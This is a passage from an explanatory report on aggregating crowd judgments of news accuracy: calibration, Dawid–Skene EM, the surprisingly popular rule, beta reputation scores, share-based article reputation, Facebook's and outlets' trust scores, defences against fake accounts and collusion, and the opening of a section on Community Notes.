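The number c measures how much a rater overstates the evidence, and b measures a lean towards answering "true". If the overconfident rater in the example has no such lean, their c is 5.4, and their rating of 0.7 becomes 0.54. A rater whose ratings are unrelated to the truth gets corrected log odds of 0 and has no influence, so the system does not need a separate rule for excluding bad raters.

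### Learning who is reliable without known answers

For news, such a track record is usually missing. The standard method for doing without one dates from 1979. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that the statisticians Dawid and Skene developed it to recover patients' true responses from answers that several people had recorded. It uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each rater's accuracy until the estimates stop changing.

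In the simplest version, raters vote true or false and each has a single accuracy. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve vote on ten claims.

1. Guess the truths. Majority vote is an obvious start.
2. Score the raters. Ana and Ben match the majority on nine claims, so their accuracy is 0.9. Cleo, Dan and Eve match it on six, so theirs is 0.6.
3. Reweight the votes. Each counts for ln(a/(1−a)), where a is the voter's accuracy.
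4. Recompute each claim's probability with the new weights, then go back to step 2 and use these probabilities in place of the first guesses.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) includes the proof that the weights in step 3 are optimal for independent raters of known accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so a "true" vote from them counts as evidence that the claim is false.

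Suppose Cleo, Dan and Eve voted true on the tenth claim and outvoted Ana and Ben. After reweighting, the votes for true add up to 1.22 and the votes for false to 4.39, so the probability that the claim is true drops to 0.04. In the next round of scoring, Ana's and Ben's scores rise to about 0.99. The scores of Cleo, Dan and Eve fall to about 0.50 because the tenth claim now counts against them, and their votes then have almost no weight.

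This is the right outcome if Ana and Ben are the two who did the research. But the votes would look the same if both had relied on one misleading website. The calculation uses only the pattern of agreement, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In the second case, each further round would raise their weights and lower everybody else's, making the error harder to correct. The method formally assumes that, once the truth of a claim is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. This assumption fails when two raters read the same partisan outlet.

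Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analysed when the procedure works. Swapping true claims with false ones and reliable raters with unreliable ones gives a second solution that fits the votes equally well. They choose the solution in which the average rater is right more than half the time, which is wrong if most of the crowd believes the same false stories. The procedure can also settle on a poor solution near its starting point. An accuracy estimate that reaches exactly 0 or 1 stays there, so Gao and Zhou keep all estimates slightly away from those values.

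Where the assumptions hold, the gains can be very large. If 100 of 10,000 raters are always right and the rest guess, majority vote gets about 16% of claims wrong. With only ten such experts, it does barely better than chance. Given enough claims, EM can find even a tiny minority of experts, because they agree with one another far more often than the guessers do.

Gao and Zhou also give a case in which majority vote beats EM. Half the raters know one subject, say politics, on which they are right 80% of the time, and guess on another, say medicine. The other half know medicine and guess on politics. If almost all the claims are about politics, EM rates the medical experts as guessers. It then decides the few medical claims mainly by the votes of the political experts, who are guessing. A simple majority does well on both subjects, because the guesses largely cancel out and the informed half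 decides each claim. A news platform covers many subjects, so it risks this problem if it gives each rater a single reliability score.

Kohli tried the method on the nine AI models. On one set of 1,000 sentence pairs, majority vote was right on 72.0% and Dawid–Skene on 70.7%. Weights set using the correct answers reached only 72.2%, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Changing the weights could not make up for the mistakes the models shared.

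### A test on 1,200 claims

Stinson and colleagues compared these rules on the largest set of probability ratings available for the purpose. They wrote 1,200 general-knowledge claims on subjects such as history, science and sport, half of them true. Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, had 20 seconds to rate each claim on a bar from 0 to 1. Of 504 people paid to take part, 376 finished all six sessions, giving 451,200 ratings in total. The researchers then drew smaller samples of these ratings to imitate a real system, in which most people rate few claims. They counted a combined rating as correct if it was above 0.5 for a true claim or below 0.5 for a false one.

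| Rule | Known answers used | Accuracy | Ratings per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater picked at random | none | about 62% | 1 |
| Majority vote | none | near 70% | 10 or more |
| Mean | none | 73%, then 75% | 10, then 100 |
| Averaged log odds | none | 77% | 50 or more |
| Averaged log odds, each rater corrected | 600 claims | 82% | 50 or more |
| EM on probability ratings | none | 83% | 50 or more |

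If raters who were right 62% of the time had made independent errors, combining ten votes would have given 77% accuracy, and combining a hundred would have given the right answer almost every time. But accuracy levelled off near 70%, which shows that participants often made the same mistakes or that many claims were hard for nearly everyone.

The mean beat majority vote because confident raters were right more often. Averaging log odds added about two more points by giving more weight to near-certain answers. Correcting everyone's ratings with the same two numbers brought no improvement, which makes sense because dividing all the log odds by the same number cannot change which side of 0.5 the average falls on. Correcting each person's ratings separately did help, significantly with as few as three ratings per claim, because it changes how much people count relative to one another.

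The EM result matters most for a news system because the method matched the individually corrected average without using any known answers, while the correction relied on 600. EM estimates how often each person uses each fifth of the scale for true claims and for false ones, rather than a single accuracy per person. It therefore treats a 0.7 as strong evidence from a cautious rater and weak evidence from a careless one. It also separated true from false claims significantly better than the original Dawid–Skene model, which first reduces each rating to a vote.

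EM needs many ratings from each person. For crowds in which each person rates only one claim, the researchers trained a model on the mean and spread of the ratings and three measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed they are. With 100 claims of known truth for training and 75 ratings per claim, the model reached about 83%. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it was no longer significantly better than simpler rules. Few news items attract 75 ratings, so the model is more useful for popular posts.

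Some participants saw imaginary coins that rewarded overconfident, honest or underconfident answers, but these incentives did not significantly change the individual ratings or the pooled results. However, the coins were worth nothing, and nobody in the experiment gained by persuading others that a claim was true. Stinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulator could earn a good record with many reliable ratings and then use it to distort a few chosen claims, a problem their method does not address.

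### How sure the result should be

A rule for combining ratings can be on the right side of 0.5 nearly every time and still give misleading probabilities. In Stinson's data, individual raters were overconfident, but the mean of their ratings and their averaged log odds were both underconfident. Summed log odds and EM were both clearly overconfident because they treat raters as independent, and so count shared evidence again with each additional rating.

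Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found the same pattern in 39 collections of human ratings for tasks such as labelling images, judging sentiment and detecting toxic comments. They grouped each method's results by stated confidence, compared that confidence with the share of results that were correct, and averaged the gaps. Majority vote, with the share of votes used as the probability, had an average gap of 12.0 percentage points and was underconfident, while Dawid–Skene had a gap of 13.6 points and was overconfident.

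The vote share is underconfident because, when 65% of a large, independent crowd gets each claim right, the majority is almost always correct but the vote share is only 0.65. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd grows, such shares (weighted or not) become calibrated only if the average rater approaches perfection. They also prove that the Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its model of the raters is correct. This explains why Dawid–Skene fails on real people, since its model assumes independent errors and theirs overlap.

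To correct this, Stinson and colleagues applied the formula with c and b again, this time to the pooled result, and fitted the two numbers on a hundred or fewer claims of known truth. On 950 other claims, the corrected probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. This step hardly changes the verdicts, but it matters for labels such as "80% likely". An operator would have to pay professionals to check about a hundred of its claims, far fewer than the 600 that Stinson's individual corrections used.

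That result comes from tests in which every claim had the same number of ratings, either 10 or 20. On a platform, some claims have five ratings and others five hundred. Double counting grows with the number of raters, so a correction fitted to small crowds would leave summed log odds overconfident for large ones. A designer could build n_eff into the rule or fit separate corrections for crowds of different sizes.

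Singer and colleagues had less success with a simpler correction that only divides the log odds by a constant. It reduced the average gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene, but only from 12.0 to 10.6 for majority vote. Blending majority vote with Dawid–Skene before the correction reduced majority vote's gap to 8.5 points, because one method's underconfidence partly offset the other's overconfidence. A gap of six to eight points is small enough for ranking posts, but large for a number that readers are meant to take literally.

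### When the majority is wrong

None of these rules helps much if most people confidently believe something false. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, addresses this problem. Raters say whether the claim is true and predict how many others will agree with them. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Suppose a rumour spreads that Millbrook's tap water failed a safety test, when the test actually concerned another town with the same name. Of the raters, 65% believe the rumour and expect 90% of people to say "true". The other 35% know about the mix-up, but they have seen how widely the rumour has spread and expect 80% to say "true". *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) gives a formula for the average prediction, which here is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8, or 86.5%. The predicted support for "false" is therefore 13.5%.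 Its actual support is 35%, and because this exceeds the prediction, "false" wins even though most raters said "true".

The rule works because people who know the right answer usually also know the common mistake, while those who make the mistake rarely know that there is another view. Asking people how sure they are would not reveal this, since they are often as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that what matters is how confident people are "that they have unique information". In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues note that the rule provably finds the truth even when experts are a minority, and that it works well when there are few options to choose from, as with true-or-false questions.

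In the original tests, which ranged from state capitals to dermatologists' diagnoses, the "surprisingly popular" rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted votes, according to PsyPost's *In crowd wisdom, the 'surprisingly popular' answer can trump ignorance* (2017). *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on forecasts of football and basketball games and of the 2018 US midterm elections. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) adapted the idea to probabilities. Its method used people's forecasts of other people's forecasts to find the experts in a crowd with no track record, and it significantly outperformed existing methods on 500 yes-or-no problems. None of these tests used news claims.

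*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the rule will produce safe, standard answers that people already coordinate on, and that finding unpopular truths requires something closer to a prediction market. A reply on the same page objects that a mistaken majority answer will have the most votes without being surprisingly popular. The reply is right about common misconceptions such as the Millbrook rumour.

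News raises a different problem because conspiracy theorists resemble experts under this rule. Both believe they know something most people don't. Suppose 20% of raters think a government is hiding deaths from a vaccine and expect 20% of people to agree with them, while the other 80% expect only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 8%, and because the actual share is higher, at 20%, the rule treats the conspiracy theory as true. A platform would need protection against this before using the rule on contested stories, such as applying it only when the raters who gave the surprising answer have a good record elsewhere.

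### From general knowledge to news

Stinson's accuracy figures are not a reliable guide to performance on news. The claims tested were general knowledge, with settled answers, and nobody wrote the false ones to deceive. Half the claims were true, which suits rules that start from even odds. On contested news, people's errors also follow party lines, so ten raters from one side may be little more informative than one. Community Notes deals with this by using matrix factorisation to model raters' viewpoints.

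Better rules also seem to help with news, but by less. With 25 ordinary raters, the best of Godel and colleagues' trained models beat the simple rules by about five points. In Stinson's test, which used twice as many ratings per claim, EM beat majority vote by about 13 points. Soprano also found that the mean did better than the median or majority vote on politicians' statements that PolitiFact and the Australian broadcaster ABC had checked.

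Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021), in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, directly compared probability ratings with votes on news. They put 900 Americans into groups of 20, and each group judged four news items from a set of 12, half of them true according to Snopes. Everyone answered alone, then twice more after seeing a summary of the group's previous answers. Some groups voted yes or no and saw the percentages, while others rated the likelihood from 0 to 100 and saw the average. The groups therefore differed in both the scale they used and the summary they saw.

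People who shared likelihoods were more likely to move towards the right answer than people who shared votes. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because somebody can move from 40 to 45 but cannot move slightly from "no" towards "yes". A fairer comparison is how often groups that began on the wrong side of 50 ended on the right side. Groups that shared likelihoods did this significantly more often, on five of six topics. Before the discussion, Republicans in these groups were 7 points more willing than Democrats to believe the items, but afterwards the difference was no longer significant. In groups that shared votes, the gap stayed at about 14 points.

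With only 12 news items, the result could depend on which stories the researchers chose. Summing log odds would also overstate the group's confidence once raters have seen its average, because their final answers then share evidence. Earlier ratings can also sway later ones, whether or not the earlier ones are right. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) lists this herding effect among the weaknesses of crowds, along with ideological bias. A platform could collect each person's rating before showing them any others and use these first answers for the sum, or it could show the average and pool the final answers with a method that allows for shared evidence.

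Raters also tend to doubt news too much. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. Adding up raters' log odds also adds up this shared bias. If every rater is too sceptical by 0.2 log odds, which turns a 0.5 into a 0.45, the sum for ten raters is off by 2, which turns a 0.5 into a 0.12. The b in the correction formula removes this bias, provided the operator has some stories known to be true from which to estimate it, and published fact-checks contain few true stories.

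Recent work on news has looked more at who rates than at how to combine the ratings. In *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026) examined how consistently trained volunteers classified the same misinformation content during the 2025 Australian election, and how well they matched an independent assessor. In *Fake news detection via wisdom of synthetic and representative crowds*, t’Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo adjusted for raters who do not resemble the public. They trained a model to predict how different kinds of people would judge a post on X, then weighted the predictions by each group's share of the population.

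Their method, which survey researchers use to correct polls, makes the pooled score more representative, though not necessarily more accurate. If a third of the population holds a mistaken view, so will a third of a perfectly weighted crowd. They also found that who appears to share fake news depends on whose judgments define it. Democrats shared less than Republicans overall, but Republicans appeared less prone to sharing it when the model used Republican raters' definitions.

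## Reputation scores for users, articles and outlets

Adjusting for demographics, as t'Serstevens and colleagues did, gives everyone in the same group the same weight. A reputation score instead depends on each rater's own record, so it rises with each correct rating and falls with each incorrect one. The same calculation works for an author or outlet, using accurate and inaccurate articles in place of correct and incorrect ratings.

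### The beta reputation

The simplest widely used score comes from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, computed it from counts of good and bad feedback. For a rater of news claims, it becomes:

reputation = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

The score adds one right answer and one wrong one to every rater's record, so a rater who has been right 8 times and wrong twice scores 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer scores 0.5, and a first correct answer raises this to 0.67 rather than to 1. The added answers matter less as the record grows, so 80 right and 20 wrong gives 0.79, close to the raw proportion of 0.8.

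The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the record. The formula gives the average of that curve, assuming every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. The curve's standard deviation falls from 0.12 after ten answers to 0.04 after a hundred, so a system that stores only the average loses information about how certain the score is. Someone with one right answer out of two and someone with 100 out of 200 both score 0.5, but the second score is much more certain.

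The score can serve as the value of a in the voting weight from the Dawid–Skene example, ln(a/(1−a)). A reputation of 0.75 gives a weight of 1.10, and a newcomer's 0.5 gives a weight of 0.

The formula ignores how easy the right answers were, which is a weakness when rating news. About 95% of the clear verdicts in archived fact-checks are "false", so a rater who gave that answer to a hundred such claims without reading them would have a reputation of about 0.94. Keeping two records per rater, one for claims that proved true and one for claims that proved false, fixes this. A rater who always answers "false" does so equally often in both records, which shows that the answers are no evidence either way.

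People's behaviour also changes over time, but the beta model gives each participant a fixed probability of behaving well (ElSalamouny, 2009). Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying the old totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the whole record never counts for more than ten new results.

If a rater gives 100 right answers and then ten wrong ones, the score is still 0.90 without forgetting, but it falls to 0.37 with a forgetting factor of 0.9. With the same factor, a rater who is never wrong can't rise above 0.92, and one who has fallen to 0.37 needs only ten right answers to get back to 0.73. Unless the system treats good and bad results differently, a designer who wants scores to drop quickly when raters turn bad must also let them recover quickly.

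### The newcomer problem

Anyone with a score below 0.5 would do better to open a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses what happens when people can freely take new names. It models a large community whose members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what each member has done under their current name. In each round some members leave and are replaced, and people occasionally cheat by mistake.

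Friedman and Resnick proved that when people can rejoin a community under new names, no stable pattern of behaviour produces much more cooperation than one in which members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Trusting newcomers would be more efficient, but cheats could then keep coming back as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick illustrate the harm of distrust with an online support group of about 400 people, most of them parents of premature babies. After a girl deceived the group for months, members agreed to give a coordinator information to show that they were such parents. The suspicion drove away some genuine newcomers.

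On a news platform, a newcomer's ratings count for little or nothing at first. If an engineer from the Millbrook water utility opens an account to correct the post about bills, the engineer's ratings have zero weight, even though no one else on the platform knows more about the claim. This will happen often with local stories and sudden events, which bring in people who have never rated anything before.

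The starting score can also determine whether a whole community works. *A Model of a Network Community with a Decentralized Reputation-Based Peer Control* (Olifer, 2017) simulates a community whose members submit documents. Three reviewers judge each document authentic or fake, and members with higher reputations are more likely to become reviewers. An "authentic" verdict raises the submitter's reputation, and a "fake" verdict lowers it.

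In most simulations, the community ended up judging every document correctly. In one, however, members who started with a reputation of 60% judged correctly only 36% of the time. Their wrong verdicts lowered the reputations of members who had submitted genuine documents, and the community's accuracy settled at 7%. When everyone started at 70% instead, the community judged every document correctly.

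The model exaggerates both outcomes because it assumes that members' accuracy follows their reputation, so a person whose score falls becomes a worse judge and a person at 100% never makes a mistake. Real people don't change in this way, but a system that learns from its own verdicts can still take influence away from its best raters if its early verdicts are mostly wrong.

### Judging articles by who shared them

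Because few people rate news but many share it, *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter* (de Alfaro, Di Pierro and colleagues, 2018) used shares in place of ratings. Between August and December 2017, the researchers collected 88 million tweets in which 9 million users linked to 5.5 million articles. They compared three methods to test whether unreliable articles could be identified by who had shared them.

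The first was logistic regression, which gives each user a weight, positive for people who tend to share reliable news and negative for people who tend to share unreliable news. An article's score is the sum of its sharers' weights, plus similar weights for the words in its title and description. This method has no weights for users who did not appear in its training data.

The second method, topic modelling, was meant to fill that gap. It groups users who tend to share the same articles, so a new user can be judged by the record of similar users. A small neural network then classified each article based on which groups had shared it.

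The third method, which the researchers call the harmonic algorithm, passes reputation back and forth between articles and users:

1. Give articles from known unreliable sites a score of −1, a sample of other articles +1, and everything else 0.
2. For each user, add up the positive scores of the articles that the user shared (call this P) and the sizes of the negative ones (N).
3. Set the user's reputation to (P − N) / (P + N + 0.04).
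4. Score each unlabelled article with the same formula, using the reputations of the people who shared it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been four rounds, then flag every article with a negative score.

A user who shared three articles with a score of +1 and one with a score of −1 gets a reputation of 2/4.04, or about 0.50. An article shared by three users with reputations of 0.5, −0.9 and −0.8 gets a score of −1.2/2.24, or about −0.54, and the system flags it. The formula is the beta reputation rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with 0.04 instead of 2 added to the denominator.

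For their labels, the researchers used two lists of dubious news sites. One, Opensources, contained 581 sites, and the other, from a company called Metacert, contained 500. The two had 331 in common. This table gives results for articles in the test period, with Opensources as the source of the labels:

| Method | Articles from listed sites that it flagged | Flagged articles that came from listed sites | False alarms, *New York Times* | False alarms, Fox News |
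|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on all articles | 61% | 38% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Logistic regression, trained on articles shared at least twice | 53% | 45% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Topic modelling | 55% | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| Harmonic, as many articles labelled good as bad | 91% | 17% | 4.1% | 40.4% |
| Harmonic, four times as many labelled good as bad | 74% | 33% | 1.4% | 8.1% |

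The researchers preferred the second version of logistic regression, although it missed nearly half of the articles from listed sites. Its false-alarm rate was generally below 1% on mainstream sites, and it found about 85% of the listed-site articles with at least ten shares. Early users of their system reacted badly when it marked obviously reliable stories as possible hoaxes, but minded much less when it missed an obscure hoax. Large newspapers also publish so much that even a 1% or 2% false-alarm rate produces many wrong labels.

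### What the site lists measured

These percentages measure how well the methods identified articles from listed sites, not how well they found false stories. The lists covered whole sites and no one checked individual articles, so a true story on a listed site counted as unreliable and a false one elsewhere counted as reliable. The researchers removed site names from the text, but the software could still learn to recognise the regular readers who keep sharing a site's articles. The experiment showed that articles from listed sites circulate among recognisable groups of people. De Alfaro and colleagues say their algorithms are too shallow to determine whether a particular article is false.

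The method also treats every share as an endorsement, so people who post a false story to mock or correct it lose reputation along with those who believe it. An outlet can lose reputation if its readers also share stories from listed sites, because this makes its own articles look suspect.

The follow-up paper *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2019) added a link between each article and its publisher, so that an outlet's reputation also affects its articles. In the version on their live system, 32% of Fox News articles got a low reputation with labels from Opensources and 2.7% with labels from Metacert. For the conservative site the *Daily Caller*, the figures were 97% and 7%, while the *New York Times* stayed below 1% with either list. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a great deal of control over the results for partisan outlets,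 even though millions of users supply the data.

The scores are better suited to finding sites that a person should look at. In one test, the researchers trained the 2018 model with one of two lists, Opensources or Metacert, and checked whether it could find sites that appeared only on the other. They treated a site as suspicious if the model flagged more than 5% of its articles. The preferred version found 75% of the sites listed only by Metacert when trained with Opensources, and 57% of those listed only by Opensources when trained with Metacert. The researchers first noticed several unreliable sites while looking for false alarms.

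The work is now mainly of historical interest. The team ran a public service, truthvalue.org, where anyone could look up an article's reputation or vote on the article, with each vote weighted by the voter's own reputation. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues described the system as still running. It drew on about a million tweets a day from Twitter's data feed, recalculated every score three times a day and made quick local updates in between. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so outsiders can no longer cheaply rebuild such a system or test whether the 2017 patterns still hold.

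### Facebook's score for people who report false news

In August 2018, The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* reported that Facebook had spent a year developing a score between 0 and 1 to predict how trustworthy a user was. Facebook let users report stories as false, and some were abusing the feature. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the newspaper that people often reported a story "simply because they disagree with the premise" or because they wanted to hurt a particular publisher.

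Facebook disputed the description the next day. In a statement in MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo*, a spokesperson called the idea of a centralised reputation score "just plain wrong" and the headline misleading. The company said it had only built a process to protect against people who indiscriminately flag news as fake. Lyons had already told the Post that users had no unified score and that this one was among thousands of behavioural signals.

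The two accounts conflict less than the statement suggests. Lyons explained by email that if someone reports an article and a fact-checker confirms that it is false, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who indiscriminately reports many articles, including true ones. This is a narrow kind of reputation score in the sense used here. The disagreement was over whether it measured a person's general trustworthiness.

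Basing the score on fact-checkers' verdicts avoids the problem in Olifer's simulation, where the crowd's mistakes feed back into its reputations. But fact-checkers cover only some stories, so someone who reports only local ones may never have one confirmed and would then have no record, however careful they are.

Facebook published neither a formula nor a test, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the weighting improved its decisions. In CJR's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it’s top secret* (2018), Mathew Ingram asked whether a low score would also affect how widely Facebook showed a person's own posts. Keeping a score secret makes it harder to game but also prevents users from contesting it. Community Notes, by contrast, publishes the code that sets its raters' weights.

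### Crowd ratings of outlets

Ingram also noted that Facebook was working on a trust score for publishers, based partly on surveys of its users. Rating outlets takes much less work than rating articles, because there are far fewer outlets and their quality changes slowly. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested whether ordinary people can rate outlets, and whether they stay honest when their answers matter.

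The researchers recruited 1,130 Americans through a survey company that uses quotas to match the national population by age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 984 completed the survey. Each person saw 30 website names from a set of 89. Ten were mainstream outlets, ten were "hyper-partisan" sites that cover real events misleadingly, and ten published mostly invented stories. People said whether they recognised each site and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely".

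Mainstream sites scored about 0.74 scale points higher than the others. Professional fact-checkers also rated 60 of the sites, and for these the crowd's average rating, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.87 with the fact-checkers' ratings. The correlation was about 0.88 for Democrats alone and about 0.7 for Republicans alone. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but did not trust the invented-news sites more.

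The correlation of 0.87 is not directly comparable with the 0.66 that Allen's crowd reached on articles, because the tasks differ. The researchers chose household names and sites on several published blacklists, and such a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result shows that people can tell CNN from a hoax site, but it is weaker evidence that they could rank twenty mid-sized outlets of varying quality. Readers also cannot use outlet scores to spot a false story in a normally reliable newspaper.

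To test for gaming, the researchers told half of the participants that the overall results would go to Facebook, so that people would see more from highly trusted sites and less from distrusted ones. This gave anyone who wanted to help their own side a reason to exaggerate. Some apparently did, because the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in each site grew slightly. But the exaggeration was about equal on both sides and cancelled out in the average. The correlation with fact-checkers was 0.88 in this group and 0.87 in the other, not a significant difference.

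This is good evidence that ordinary users will not spoil such a survey out of partisanship, but weaker evidence about a real system, because participants took part once, as individuals, with no campaign telling them what to answer. A permanent rating system that visibly affected publishers' traffic would give publishers and activists a reason to organise. Partisan differences also cancel out only if the two parties have equal weight, so the platform has to know or infer its raters' politics.

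The larger problem was that participants recognised only about 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. Their ratings of the sites they knew covered the full range. Distrusting unfamiliar outlets helps against new hoax sites, but it also penalises good small ones. A feed that used these ratings would demote the Millbrook paper because most Americans have never heard of it.

Counting only ratings from people who know a site would make the scores worse, because those who visit hoax sites tend to believe them. Epstein and colleagues suggest showing raters sample articles first, or having people rate individual articles without seeing the publisher and averaging those ratings into a score for the outlet. The study tested neither proposal. The second would reduce the labour savings, though only a sample of each outlet's articles would need rating.

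### Readers who choose whom to trust

All these scores are the same for every reader, but Jøsang and Ismail argue that a reputation always reflects someone's point of view and is never objective. Their system can therefore compute a separate score for each reader, which gives less weight to reports from people the reader trusts less.

Suppose you have seen Ana be right eight times and wrong twice. She tells you that an outlet you don't know has published eight accurate stories and two inaccurate ones. Under their formula, her ten observations count as if you had seen 2 accurate stories and 0.5 inaccurate ones yourself. The outlet's score for you is (2 + 1)/(2.5 + 2), or 0.67, while Ana's own score for it is 0.75. If Ana is repeating what Ben told her, and she trusts Ben as much as you trust her, your score for the outlet falls to 0.61. Each extra link moves the score closer to 0.5, and if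 you have no record of a source's accuracy, its reports have no effect.

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and David Karger built tools of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their browser extension works without the platforms' cooperation. It lets people mark content anywhere on the web as accurate or inaccurate and see the assessments of people they have chosen to trust. EUNOMIA, a project funded by the European Union, brought trust ratings to Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers. Mastodon suits such a design because it has no central company that could impose one score on everyone. Jahanbakhsh and Karger's user studies lasted a week or two and mainly examined how people used and perceived the tools. They were not designed to show whether users ended up believing fewer false stories.

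The practical obstacle is that trusted people rate too few posts. A reader who trusts 20 people, each of whom rates five posts a week, gets at most 100 ratings a week, so most posts in the reader's feed will have none. Including friends of friends adds more ratings, but discounting makes them count for less. Readers could also trust a few organisations that rate many posts, such as fact-checkers, but the readers who most need these organisations may be the least likely to choose them.

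### Fake accounts and collusion

Personal trust networks are harder to manipulate than shared scores. In a system with one score for everyone, a person can open many accounts to outvote the others (a Sybil attack), or several people can agree to rate each other highly. In a personal trust network, fake accounts have no effect on a reader who trusts none of them.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the sellers had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. Stinson and colleagues warned of this manipulation, in which a rater builds a good record and then abuses it.

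The harmonic algorithm is especially open to this, because its tiny head start lets an account gain a high reputation very quickly. An account that shares a single article labelled reliable gets a reputation of 1/1.04, or 0.96, compared with 0.67 for one right answer under the ordinary beta formula. If five new accounts each shared one such article and then the flagged article in the earlier example, the flagged article's first-round score would rise from −0.54 to 0.51. De Alfaro and colleagues suspected that some of the most influential accounts in their logistic models were already bots.

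Manoel and Vicente (2012), in *Statistical mechanics of reputation systems in autonomous networks*, simulated collusion. In their model, reliable members rate others truthfully and unreliable members do the reverse, so unreliable members praise one another and criticise reliable ones. Random errors then flip some of the ratings. If 70% of members are reliable, each member has ratings from three others, and errors flip one rating in five, their formula gives an error rate of 32% for a majority vote, compared with 30% for assuming that everyone is reliable.

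A method that jointly estimates the reliability of raters and of the people they rate did considerably better. It treats praise from a suspect member as a bad sign, so the colluders' mutual support counts against them. But like the Dawid–Skene procedure, the method assumes that most members are reliable, so a majority of fake accounts would reverse its results.

In Olifer's simulation, colluders did the most damage when they usually behaved well. He added a group whose members submitted only documents that favoured their cause, approved all such documents from others and rejected any that contradicted it. The community still judged every document correctly if the group made up no more than 20% of members and often submitted fakes, because the fakes destroyed its members' reputations. When two rival groups each made up 30% of the community and submitted genuine documents as often as their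 reputations allowed, some members kept full reputations and continued to review, and the community judged only about 70% of documents correctly.

Designers have three general defences, each with a drawback. One is to make new identities hard to get. Friedman and Resnick discuss an entry fee, which makes it costly to discard a bad record but shuts out people who can't afford it. They also propose that a certifying body issue each person only one identifier per community, without linking it to the person's real name. People could remain anonymous but could not start again, though everyone would have to trust the certifier to check who is a real person.

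Another defence lets trust start only from accounts that the operator has already verified. Each verified account divides a fixed amount of trust among the people it vouches for, who pass on part of what they receive. If one real person mistakenly gives two units to a fake account, the thousand fakes behind it have only two units to share, however often they vouch for one another. The harmonic algorithm also starts from known items, but it has no fixed total, so every new account can earn almost full reputation. A fixed total disadvantages honest newcomers whom nobody knows. *Proof-of-Reputation* (Aluko and Kolonin, 2021) proposes a related rule for blockchains, in which ratings count more when they come from participants with higher reputations, and old ratings gradually lose weight.

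Epstein and colleagues favour having the platform invite raters at random, as a pollster would. If 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake and anybody can rate, all 10,000 can rate an article that has 50 honest ratings. If the platform instead invites 100 accounts at random, on average one will be fake. It can also exclude accounts with suspicious activity.

Inviting raters works less well if most people ignore the invitation. Suppose 1% of a platform's accounts are fake and the platform invites 2,000 accounts. If every fake account answers but only 5% of the real ones do, about 20 fake accounts and 99 real ones would reply, so fakes would make up 17% of the raters.

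## Community Notes and agreement between opposing raters

Random invitations limit what an organised group of raters can achieve. Community Notes lets contributors choose what to rate and relies instead on bridging, which means a note needs helpful ratings from "enough contributors from different points of view", in X's words. Meta's *Community Notes* has the same condition.

Birdwatch's original majority rule required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues on X's team explain that simply counting votes would have left the system open to manipulation, because the ratings and the code were public. Bridging did best among the replacements they tested, which included variants of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.

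### From writing to publication

Suppose a contributor adds this note to the Millbrook post about water bills, with a link to the tariffs: "The average bill rose 80%, from $40 to $72, according to the utility's published tariffs." New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once their Rating Impact reaches 5. This score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Contributors lose the ability to write notes if at least three of their five latest notes end up with the status Not Helpful.

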